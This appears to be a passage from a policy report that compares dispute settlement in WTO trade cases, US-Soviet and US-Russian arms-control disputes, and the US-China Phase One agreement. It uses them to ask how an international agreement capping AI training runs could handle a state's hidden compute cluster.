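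A WTO complaint begins with consultations between the two governments. If they fail, the complaining state asks the Dispute Settlement Body, on which all members sit, to set up a panel, normally of three experts. The accused state can block the first request but not the second. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that China blocked a first request in February 2026, when the European Union challenged its rules on patent licences. After the panel has ruled, either side may appeal. If the accused state loses, it then gets a "reasonable period of time" to comply.

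If the loser does not comply by the deadline, the winner may ask for permission to suspend some of its own trade promises to the loser, usually by raising tariffs. If the loser disputes the amount, arbitrators cap it at the harm from the continuing violation. Members authorise the retaliation by reverse consensus too, so the loser cannot block that either. The winner then imposes the tariffs itself. The WTO collects no fines, other members need not join in, and the loser normally pays nothing for harm done before the deadline.

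### China's case against American anti-dumping duties

In December 2013 China complained about how the United States calculated anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that a foreign company sells at unfairly low prices. One method, "zeroing", ignored sales above the benchmark price, which made the average underpricing look larger. Another treated all Chinese exporters that could not prove their independence from the state as a single company, with a single and often high duty.

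The WTO adopted a ruling against both practices in May 2017 and gave the United States until 22 August 2018 to change them. When it missed the deadline, China asked to retaliate by $7.043 billion a year. McDaniel and Vermulst (2020), in *United States*, describe how the arbitrators reached about half that figure. They had to estimate how much China would have exported if the United States had obeyed the ruling, which depended on what the lawful duties would have been. For many of the exporters treated as one company, the arbitrators assumed no duty. McDaniel and Vermulst find the reasons for this weak and think the arbitrators went beyond their task by considering violations that nobody had proved in the original case.

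On 1 November 2019, almost six years after the complaint, the arbitrators set the ceiling on China's retaliation at $3.579 billion a year, but did not require China to retaliate. It was the first such award for China, according to an AFP report carried by Rappler. In a second case, on American duties against subsidised goods, China complained in May 2012 and won a ceiling of $645 million a year in January 2022. China had asked for $2.4 billion and the United States had argued for $120 million, according to WITA, a Washington trade association.

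None of this brought the United States into compliance. At an April 2026 meeting, the American delegation said it would "consult with interested parties on options" for carrying out the 2017 ruling, according to the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026).

The World Trade Organization's dispute system has had better results. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained in March 2012 about China's export quotas on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. They won in August 2014, and China dropped the quotas at the start of 2015. In 2025 China restricted rare-earth exports again, this time citing national security.

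### Appeals to an empty court

WTO members appoint appeal judges by ordinary consensus, so any one of them can block an appointment. The United States did so repeatedly under the first Trump administration, and by 11 December 2019 too few judges remained to hear new appeals. The Biden administration did not reverse the policy, according to Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. The United States objects that the judges made new rules that Congress never approved, a complaint it repeated in April 2026. On 23 June 2026 it blocked, for the 98th time, a proposal from 130 members to fill the vacancies, according to Kanth's *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (2026).

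Members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can now appeal to a court with no judges and leave the case there indefinitely. The United States and China have both done so. In September 2020 a panel ruled against the tariffs that the first Trump administration had imposed on Chinese goods. The United States appealed the following month, arguing that the Phase One trade agreement with China had settled the matter outside the WTO. China had retaliated against those tariffs without waiting for authorisation, and it appealed after a panel ruled against its retaliation in August 2023.

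In the most recent example, China complained in March 2024 about American clean energy tax credits, which gave a bonus for using domestic products. On 30 January 2026 a panel found that the credits broke trade rules and recommended that the United States withdraw them by 1 October, according to ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*. The United States appealed on 24 February, and the WTO removed the ruling from the agenda of the meeting that would have adopted it. Naidu (2026) argues in *Into the Void* that the governments most eager for new limits on other countries' subsidies have been willing to evade rulings against their own.

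Reverse consensus still works where the judges ruled before the paralysis, where the losing government does not appeal, or where both governments accept a substitute for the judges. The United States did not appeal a 2021 ruling against its duties on Spanish olives, so the WTO could adopt that ruling and later authorise the European Union to retaliate. The EU and China belong to a group of members that has agreed to use arbitrators in place of the missing judges, but the United States has not joined.

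| Case | From complaint to decision | What the losing state did |
|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua v. United States | April 1984 to June 1986 | Vetoed two resolutions calling for compliance |
| Philippines v. China | January 2013 to July 2016 | Rejected the award |
| China v. United States, anti-dumping duties | December 2013 to November 2019 | Still reporting on its "options" in April 2026 |
| China v. United States, clean-energy credits | March 2024 to January 2026 | Appealed to a court with no judges |

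### What would have to carry over to AI?

A and B could write reverse consensus into an AI agreement, so that a tribunal's ruling would stand unless both of them, including the winner, agreed to drop it. Their consent to the tribunal's jurisdiction would have to be in the agreement itself, without reservations, and would have to cover any case filed before a party left. Otherwise, once inspectors found the cluster, B could withdraw its consent, as Shultz tried to do for the United States in 1984.

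The agreement would also need to restrict the usual exception for national security, because if each state could interpret that exception for itself, it would cover almost everything in an agreement about powerful AI. In its defence of the clean-energy credits, the United States claimed a right to take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security (USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2025)). WTO panels rejected a similar defence of American steel tariffs in December 2022, and Washington also appealed those rulings to the WTO's appeals body, which cannot hear cases. That same month, when China complained about American export controls on advanced chips, Washington replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle questions of national security.

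The WTO's other weakness is that a single member can block the appointment of appeal judges. Governments could avoid this by appointing judges for long terms before any dispute and naming an outside official to fill vacancies. An outside official filled the vacancies in the South China Sea case, so China's refusal to appoint an arbitrator did not delay the hearing for long.

### Secret evidence and short deadlines

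Evidence is a harder problem, because A may have learned of the cluster from a spy or an intercepted message that it does not want to reveal, and B will not want foreign judges to read its code. The ICJ faced similar problems in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Britain refused to give the Court a naval document, citing secrecy, and the Court did not hold the refusal against it. The judges also recognised that Britain could hardly collect direct proof in Albanian waters, so they relied on circumstantial evidence, such as Albania's close watch on the channel, to conclude that Albania must have known about the mines.

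A tribunal could reason the same way about a data centre, since only B controls access to it. If B refused to explain a building that drew enough electricity for 100,000 chips, the tribunal could infer that B was hiding something. This inference would support a ruling that B had failed to declare the cluster, but it would be weaker evidence that B had broken the cap on training runs. An inspectorate would help by giving the judges evidence that came from neither side's intelligence service.

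Trade disputes move too slowly for AI. The fastest ruling in the table, on clean-energy credits, took 22 months, while the hidden cluster could finish its run in about five weeks. Courts can act faster by issuing interim orders, which apply until the case is decided. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine 18 days after Ukraine filed its case. At that speed, an order to switch off the cluster would arrive about halfway through a run that began on the day A filed. Russia ignored the order, and B could do the same.

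Retaliation would also be harder to measure. Trade arbitrators can estimate lost exports in dollars, although McDaniel and Vermulst show how open to dispute these estimates can be. Nobody has a comparable way to estimate the harm from a forbidden training run, especially if B keeps the resulting model. The closest equivalent to raising tariffs would be to let A exceed the same limit by the same amount, but this would add a second dangerous model. The tribunal could instead allow A to withhold chips, or data that it owes B under the agreement. The law of countermeasures already permits some responses of this kind without a ruling, but each government then judges for itself whether the other has broken the agreement and how strongly it may respond.

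A tribunal would be useful to A mainly because it could settle those two questions. When China asked for $7 billion in retaliation, the arbitrators cut the figure in half, and a similar limit might keep a dispute over one cluster from destroying the whole agreement. A ruling could also matter to the Dutch government, which controls exports of ASML's machines. The ruling would not oblige the government to restrict sales to B, but it could do so based on an independent judgment instead of only A's accusation.

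## How did Washington and Moscow handle each other's breaches?

International law lets a state respond to a treaty breach without first going to a court, an inspectorate or the Security Council. Washington and Moscow relied on this in their arms-control agreements, none of which gave a third party the power to decide who had cheated. Three disputes tested this arrangement: one over a Siberian radar that the United States spotted in 1983, another over a Russian cruise missile that helped end a treaty in 2019, and a third over Russia's halt to inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons.

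### What may an injured state do alone?

The most drastic response to a breach is to suspend or end the treaty. Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state do this to a two-party treaty, in whole or in part, if the other side commits a material breach. A material breach is repudiating the treaty without a legal ground, or violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of it. If a treaty has many parties, the others can end it over a breach only if they all agree, but a state that the breach specially affects may suspend its own obligations towards the violator. Any party may suspend its obligations altogether if the breach radically changes every party's position, a rule the drafters wrote with disarmament treaties in mind.

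In the hypothetical AI case, A would say that B's undeclared cluster was a material breach, because nobody can check a cap on training runs without knowing where the chips are. B would call it a paperwork failure, too minor to be a material breach. Under the Convention, A would notify B in writing and normally wait three months for an objection. If B objected and the two could not settle the matter within a year, either could ask for conciliation, which ends in a non-binding report. But the United States signed the Convention without ratifying it, and the Soviet Union and China both joined with a reservation rejecting the article on conciliation.

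A countermeasure is milder because it leaves the treaty in force. The injured state withholds something it owes until the violator complies. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 rules, it must first call on the other state to stop. Its response must be proportionate and aim to bring the other state back into compliance, and should be reversible as far as possible. It may not use force, and it must still follow the procedure the two have agreed for settling disputes. If it turns out that the other state did nothing unlawful, the countermeasure is itself a breach.

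The main arms treaties between Washington and Moscow let either party withdraw without a breach by the other, if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty this way in June 2002, after six months' notice, because it wanted to build missile defences. It did not claim that Russia had cheated. New START required three months' notice, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests four months for an AI agreement.

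### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. Each side feared that the other might build such a defence quickly once it decided to, so the treaty restricted large radars, the component that took longest to build. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward.

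In July 1983, American intelligence found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced northeast across Soviet territory. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, told his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, that the radar broke the ABM Treaty and asked Moscow to stop building it. Starodubov called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track spacecraft. Ellis replied that it looked like other Soviet warning radars, filled an obvious gap in their coverage, and could not follow Soviet spacecraft as they launched or landed. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) describes the exchange from a leaked secret report.

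The ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission to consider compliance questions. One delegation from each government met in private, and each side chose what information to provide. The Commission had no neutral member and no power to rule. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* adds that the Reagan administration played down the Commission's role between 1981 and 1985, and that public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful talks there harder. In February 1985 the administration, which had previously called the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk "almost certainly" a violation, called it a definite one.

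Moscow knew that the accusation was correct. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who worked on defence, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI. The National Security Archive has published a translation. But Washington's public account of the radar's purpose was questionable. The administration said it suited a nationwide missile defence. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) says that a CIA report of June 1986 had correctly concluded that the radar was meant to close a gap in early warning, and that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place to be near transport and save money. Washington did not declassify the report until 2000. The CIA's explanation was less alarming than the public one, but the radar was still a breach because Article VI restricts where early-warning radars can be built.

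In September 1987 a Soviet physicist, Yevgeny Velikhov, got permission to show the radar site to members of Congress, who took more than a thousand photographs. In October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered Secretary of State George Shultz a one-year halt in construction. Shultz said the United States would accept only dismantlement. On 21 November, six senior Soviet officials set out their bargaining position in a memo, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* (National Security Archive). They wanted to trade the radar for limits on two American ones, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, which they said broke the treaty by being outside American territory. As a last resort, they would dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years.

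The two governments reviewed the treaty in Geneva in August 1988. The real bargaining took place over private lunches between William Burns, the head of the American delegation, and Viktor Karpov of the Soviet foreign ministry. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces the reports Burns phoned to Washington. Karpov offered to fit baffles that would restrict the radar to tracking objects in space, and later suggested the two countries run it together. He said a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying the radar, and asked the Americans not to "rub its nose in it" if Moscow gave way. Burns rejected every offer short of demolition.

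The review ended without agreement. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) said that the radar made any future agreement on long-range nuclear weapons or on defences and space impossible. In it, the United States also threatened to declare the radar a material breach. That declaration would have given the United States legal grounds to abandon the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

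Washington looked for a way to let Moscow give in gracefully. In their September 1988 memo *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie advised Shultz to insist on destroying the two antennas and the buildings that held them. The power supply and support buildings might stay, and the two governments could issue a statement expressing satisfaction with the treaty. They wanted to remove the warning capability and ensure that building a new radar there would again take years. Moscow tried one more alternative, handing the station to the Soviet Academy of Sciences for space research. An ambassador told the Los Angeles Times, in *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*, that the dispute had become "very much a matter of 'face'".

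In September 1989 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the new secretary of state, James Baker, that the Soviet Union would dismantle the whole station. On 23 October he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the station "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He said the leadership had taken some time to learn the truth. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 memo. Moscow had received neither the ten-year promise nor any concession on Thule and Fylingdales. The two countries signed the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991.

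### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres but allowed missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, which made violations hard to recognise. The United States saw Russia begin testing a cruise missile in 2008, but needed several more tests to establish that Russia was developing it for use on land. In 2018 the US director of national intelligence, Daniel Coats, said Russia had disguised the programme by splitting the tests. It first flew the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for testing a ship- or air-launched missile. It then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher, so neither test alone proved a breach.

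American officials first raised the missile with Russia in May 2013 and publicly accused Moscow of a violation in July 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that some members of Congress asked why it had taken so long. Two senators wondered whether the Obama administration had kept quiet to protect New START, which the Senate approved in December 2010. The same history supports a more innocent explanation, that the intelligence agencies needed the later tests to be sure of the violation.

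Russia responded with accusations against the United States. It said that American target missiles used in defence tests had the range of banned missiles, that armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile, and that the MK-41 launchers at a missile-defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Washington replied that the target missiles had never carried weapons, that drones return to base, and that the launchers in Romania lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk. The Congressional Research Service finds the Russian reading of the launcher rule inconsistent with the treaty's text, but calls the definitions "somewhat circular" and suggests that Washington might have done more to reassure Moscow. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a land-based cruise missile from an MK-41 launcher. The Pentagon said that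 this launcher differed from those in Romania, but the test made the Russian complaint look more plausible.

The treaty's forum for such complaints was the Special Verification Commission, which had to meet if either party asked. Article XIII, quoted in Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016), gave it the task of resolving compliance questions, but it was again a meeting of the parties with no judge. It met in November 2016 and December 2017 without progress. The two governments' technical experts met three other times. The State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) says Washington gave Russia the Russian name for the vehicle carrying the launcher, the companies involved, the coordinates of the tests and information about the missile's range.

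Moscow complained that it had received no evidence and denied for more than four years that the missile existed. In late 2017 Washington published the missile's Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then admitted having the missile but said it had never flown as far as 480 kilometres.

The diplomacy may have delayed the missile's deployment. In December 2015 Rose Gottemoeller, an American under secretary of state, told Congress that exposing the programme had kept Russia from deploying the missile, but Russia deployed it a year later.

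On 4 December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. At a final meeting in Geneva in January, Russia offered to show the 9M729 and demonstrate its range if the United States showed that the Romanian launchers could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused, saying that an inspection could not establish the missile's range and that Russia had to destroy it. Russia then displayed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés, but American and NATO officials stayed away. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

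The United States had suspended the treaty and given notice of withdrawal at the same time. Suspension let it start developing its own missiles immediately, while the notice period gave Russia six months to change its mind, which Russia did not do. In 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia was firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, the missile now has a range that the treaty banned. This fits the American account better than the Russian one, though it doesn't prove that the missile had that range in 2014, since Russia has had years to improve it.

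### New START: the inspections that stopped

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year, and the two exchanged detailed data on their forces. Both paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia barred inspectors from its bases. It invoked the treaty's clause on temporary exemptions and complained that Western sanctions kept its own inspectors from travelling. It also postponed a meeting of the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission, due that November.

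In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had broken the New START treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to meet in the treaty's Commission within 45 days of a request. It said the treaty's exemption clause covered special conditions at particular sites, and Russia had not named any. Neither government needed secret evidence to establish these facts, because Russia had refused the inspections openly. But because Russia also refused to attend the Commission, the two had no agreed place to discuss them.

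The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* quotes the Russian foreign ministry's reply that concessions would be "unjustified, untimely, and inappropriate" until Washington ended its hostile policy. Russia objected mainly to American support for Ukraine. On 21 February President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would suspend its participation in New START. Reuters noted that he did not withdraw, and Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. Russia also accused the United States of wrongly removing converted bombers and submarine launch tubes from the count.

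Washington responded to Russia's suspension of New START with countermeasures, though it might have declared a material breach and suspended the treaty too. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) calls Russia's suspension "legally invalid", which meant Russia still had to meet all its treaty obligations. The United States would have given up that argument by lawfully suspending the treaty itself. The United States stopped its half-yearly data exchange in March. From 1 June it also withheld notices about the status and location of its missiles and launchers, withheld flight data from missile tests, and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia's violation of New START* (2023) reports Washington's explanation that Russia had stopped sending the same notices.

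Washington's response met the usual legal tests. Ukrainska Pravda (2023) quotes the State Department calling the measures "proportionate, reversible". Washington kept to the treaty's limits and continued to warn Russia before missile launches, under a separate agreement. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States also kept publishing overall totals of its forces, and the two countries have exchanged more than 25,000 notices since the treaty took effect.

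The countermeasures did not bring Russia back. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* quotes an American official as saying, the day after they took effect, that Moscow had "refused to change their current course". In June 2023 Washington proposed talks without preconditions on what should follow the treaty, but Russia later rejected them, again because of Ukraine. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, warned that each side would become less sure over time that the other was observing the warhead limit.

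New START had to expire on 5 February 2026 because the two countries had used its only extension in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe its limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Trump first called that a good idea, but when the treaty expired he rejected an extension and said experts should negotiate a better treaty. The expiry ended the obligation to admit inspectors, so Russia never had to correct its breach. It also ended the legal limits on both arsenals, which neither government had renounced during the dispute.

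| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile | New START inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Standing Consultative Commission, then foreign ministers | Special Verification Commission and expert meetings | Bilateral Consultative Commission, which Russia would not attend |
| Evidence | Satellite detection, then a visit by members of Congress | Test coordinates, company names and range data, given privately | Russia's open refusal |
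| Time from first dispute to outcome | July 1983 to October 1989 | May 2013 to August 2019 | August 2022 to February 2026 |
| American remedy | Refusal to conclude new arms agreements, threat to declare a material breach | Declaration of material breach, suspension, withdrawal | Countermeasures |
| Result | Dismantled | Treaty ended | Treaty expired with the breach uncorrected |

### Why did Moscow correct only the radar?

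The disputes over the radar and the missile each lasted six years and three months, and in both, Washington threatened to treat the violation as a material breach. The threat was much stronger in 1988, because Moscow wanted to keep the treaty. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, would eventually have required Washington to break out of the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union could hardly afford to compete with the programme, and the radar gave Washington an excuse to leave. The ten-year promise that the Soviet memo sought in 1987 shows that Moscow was most worried about an American exit. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed that Shevardnadze's admission removed the American argument that Soviet violations justified the programme, as he no doubt intended.

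Russia had much less reason to save the INF Treaty. In 2007 its defence minister told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Russia may have stayed in the treaty to delay an American response while it developed the 9M729. In that case, an American withdrawal would have done Russia little harm and spared it the blame for leaving first. The Trump administration had its own reasons to leave. The White House (2019) complained that China and Iran, which the treaty did not bind, each had more than 1,000 missiles of the banned range. By then neither government valued the treaty enough to make a major concession for it.

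New START was different because both governments said they wanted its limits. But Russia did not want American inspectors at its nuclear bases while the United States was arming Ukraine. The American countermeasures mostly withheld information that Russia had shown it was willing to do without, so they put little pressure on it. They made sense for a government that wanted to preserve the limits, but Washington had no stronger measure short of ending the treaty.

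Washington's refusal to conclude new agreements also gave it leverage over the radar, because Gorbachev wanted a treaty on long-range weapons. Shevardnadze told parliament that giving up the radar would open the way to that treaty. Asia Times likewise credits sustained pressure from Reagan and then George H. W. Bush. But Washington applied the condition selectively, signing the INF Treaty in December 1987 while the radar was still standing. Washington had no comparable incentive to offer after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, because the two countries were not close to an agreement that Russia wanted badly enough to give up a missile for.

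Pressure alone cannot explain the result, because it achieved nothing before Gorbachev took power in 1985. He and Shevardnadze wanted better relations and were willing to admit past mistakes, but they still needed more than four years to overcome opposition at home. The radar was also easy to give up because the Soviet Union had never finished it, while the 9M729 was already in service with several battalions when Washington demanded its destruction. A State Department paper on more than 35 years of American compliance findings argues that Moscow's violations rise and fall with tension between the two countries. The paper is the accuser's own account, but these three cases fit its argument.

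The kind of evidence mattered too. Nobody could hide a radar as tall as a 22-storey building or dispute which way it faced, and satellites could confirm its demolition. But nobody can tell a missile's maximum range by looking at it. An AI dispute could involve both kinds of evidence, since satellites might find B's data centre but could not show whether its chips had trained a forbidden model.

### Private commissions without a judge

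The commissions met in private partly so that each side could discuss its weapons and show what it knew without making it public. Privacy also seems to have made concessions easier. At his lunches with Burns, Karpov could mention a split in the Kremlin and suggest joint operation without committing his government. A public hearing might have made Soviet officials defend the radar more stubbornly, because they cared so much about losing face.

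Privacy in the INF dispute kept outsiders from judging the competing claims. Washington said it had given Russia ample evidence, and Russia said it had received none. Even America's allies were cautious. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment", and NATO's foreign ministers did not fully endorse the American finding until that December, more than four years after Washington had made it public.

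A judge would probably have changed little at Krasnoyarsk, since Moscow had privately conceded the legal point by the end of 1986 and was bargaining over terms. The INF dispute is a better case for an independent body. When the United States rejected Russia's offer of mutual demonstrations in January 2019, no neutral party could examine the missile and the launchers instead, and the treaty's own inspections had ended in 2001. If Russia had let them in, independent experts with access to the missile, its fuel capacity and its flight data could have estimated its range much better than a public display did.

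## What remedies have the United States and China accepted between themselves?

The United States and China have signed one agreement that sets out what each may do if the other breaks it, the Phase One trade agreement of 15 January 2020. Like the American treaties with Moscow, it does not provide for a judge to settle disputes, but it regulates retaliation more closely than they did. The two governments have agreed on much less about AI.

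### The Phase One bargain

The agreement paused a trade war that had started with an American investigation. In August 2017 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) began examining how China treated foreign technology and intellectual property. It acted under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it investigate foreign trade practices and retaliate, usually with tariffs. The first tariffs, in 2018, covered about $50 billion of Chinese imports a year. China responded with tariffs of its own, and the United States extended its tariffs to another $200 billion of goods, according to USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025).

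In Phase One, China promised changes on intellectual property, forced technology transfer, agriculture and financial services. It also promised to buy more than $535 billion of American goods and services over 2020 and 2021. The United States cut one group of tariffs from 15% to 7.5% and suspended another. It kept the 25% tariffs on the original $250 billion of Chinese goods, so it could still offer to remove them if China kept its promises.

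### How a complaint works

Chapter 7 of the agreement created a dispute office in each government. A government that thinks the other has broken the agreement files a complaint, which the agreement calls an "appeal", with the other government's office. Article 7.4, reproduced in *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020), requires the complaint to be in writing and detailed enough for a proper assessment. It need not identify the company affected, which presumably protects American firms that fear reprisals in China. The accused government then assesses the complaint against itself. Neither government may publish anything about it unless both agree.

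Talks then move up through three levels:

1. Designated officials from both governments try to resolve the complaint.
2. If they fail, it can go to a deputy US trade representative and a Chinese vice minister.
3. If they fail too, it can go to the US trade representative and a Chinese vice premier.

When the agreement took effect on 14 February 2020, USTR (2020) said the whole procedure would take about 90 days. Officials at the same three levels were also to meet monthly, quarterly and twice a year to review progress, whether or not either side had complained.

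If the top officials cannot settle the matter, the two governments quickly consult on how to respond to the complaining government's losses, and carry out any response they agree on. If they do not agree, the complaining government may act alone by suspending one of its own obligations or taking another measure "in a proportionate way that it considers appropriate", to prevent escalation and keep trade normal. It must give notice, and the accused government can call an urgent meeting of the top officials before the measure takes effect.

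The accused government's options under Phase One at that point are unusually narrow. If it considers that the other side acted in good faith, it may not retaliate or challenge the measure. If it considers that the other side acted in bad faith, "the remedy is to withdraw from this Agreement". The general law of countermeasures would instead allow a state that suffers an unjustified measure to respond with a proportionate one of its own.

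The Phase One trade agreement lets the complaining government decide for itself whether a breach occurred and how large a response is proportionate. Earlier US trade agreements had used neutral panels. The one with South Korea, for example, sends unresolved disputes to three arbitrators, with a chair from a third country. In the WTO, arbitrators also cap retaliation. *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter*, published the day the agreement's text came out, doubts that the Phase One clause added much. The Trump administration was already imposing tariffs whenever Chinese practices displeased it, and without a neutral ruling China had no more reason than before to accept the tariffs.

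The clause could still be useful. In 2018 each round of retaliation led to a larger one, and a ban on retaliating against a good-faith penalty would stop that after one step. But the accused government judges whether the penalty was imposed in good faith, and a government angry enough to retaliate is unlikely to accept that it was. Although the wording treats both sides alike, most of the new promises were China's, so in practice the clause mainly gave Washington a right to punish and Beijing a right to leave the agreement.

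Under this procedure, A would send its evidence about the hidden cluster to an office of B's own government. B could finish a five-week training run almost eight weeks before the talks ended. After the talks, A could suspend some of its own duties. If B thought this unfair, its only remedy would be to leave the agreement that capped its training runs.

### The purchases China did not make

The agreement called for China to buy $200 billion more over two years than it would have at its 2017 level. According to the American export data that USTR cites, China's purchases fell short of the total commitment by more than $217 billion, or about two-fifths. On these figures, China bought less under the agreement than it had before the trade war.

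The pandemic explains some of this, because it had already shut down much of China when the agreement took effect. The agreement provided for consultations if a natural disaster or other unforeseeable event delayed either party. But China fell short in almost every category of purchases, and monthly trade statistics publicly showed the shortfall as it grew, which is clearer evidence than an AI inspectorate will usually have.

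Even so, neither the first Trump administration nor the Biden administration is known to have filed an appeal. Appeals are confidential, so one may have gone unreported, but a penalty such as a new tariff would have been public, and Washington announced none under Chapter 7.

On 24 October 2025, almost four years after the purchase period ended, the second Trump administration opened a new Section 301 investigation into whether China had kept its Phase One commitments, including those on intellectual property and technology transfer. USTR requested consultations with Beijing, as American law requires, set a public hearing for 16 December and asked which tariffs, service fees or import limits would be appropriate. The United States both brings and decides a Section 301 case, and the procedure does not bar Chinese counter-retaliation as Chapter 7 does.

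In *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation into China's Implementation of Phase One* (2025), the law firm Baker Botts found it odd that USTR's announcement did not mention the agreement's dispute chapter, Chapter 7, whose stated purpose was to avoid escalation. The closest the announcement came was a reference to five years of "U.S. engagement". Baker Botts reads Chapter 7 as optional, because it says a party "may" submit an appeal. The firm adds that USTR also had an alternative to a new investigation under US law, because the Trade Act already let it act against a country that fails to carry out an agreement settling an earlier Section 301 case.

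Washington may have wanted bargaining power more than a ruling. Six days after the investigation opened, Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and the two agreed on a trade truce. Chapter 7 did not stop a government from skipping the agreed procedure and using its own stronger laws. An AI agreement could avoid this flaw by including a promise like the one WTO members make, not to punish one another for breaches of WTO rules without first going through the WTO's dispute system, though governments have broken that promise.

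### The 2015 understanding on cyber theft

An earlier promise concerned conduct that is much harder to observe than trade. On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he and President Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes, which both governments do. They also set up a hotline and regular talks between senior officials, and agreed to respond to each other's requests for help in investigating cyberattacks. The understanding was not a treaty, and it provided for no inspectors or penalties.

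Beijing had reasons to make the promise. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and in April 2015 Obama had signed an order allowing sanctions over cyberattacks. Before Xi's visit, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to impose such sanctions.

Whether China kept its word is disputed. The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that successful intrusions by groups it believed to be based in China had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement, so the promise cannot explain all of it. CrowdStrike, another security company, said attempts to hack American firms had continued in the weeks after the announcement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was violating the understanding, although he agreed that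 attacks had dropped considerably after 2015. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with hacking companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and officials said the campaign violated the understanding. China denied it and accused the United States of large-scale cyber theft.

No third party could settle disputes over intrusions. An investigator would have had to show who was behind an intrusion and that its aim was commercial, since the same break-in at an aircraft maker could serve an air force or a rival manufacturer. A cap on AI training would likewise require an investigator to establish the purpose of B's cluster. The United States resorted to indictments, but it could not arrest the accused while they stayed in China.

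The two countries were still arguing over theft in October 2026, when China's commerce ministry objected to new American sanctions on Chinese companies for alleged "theft of trade secrets", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

### What the two governments have agreed about AI

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They expect to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

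In May the United States and China agreed on a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by stability, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing a doctrine. A few days later the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI (South China Morning Post, 2026). Their one previous meeting on the subject, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without an agreement.

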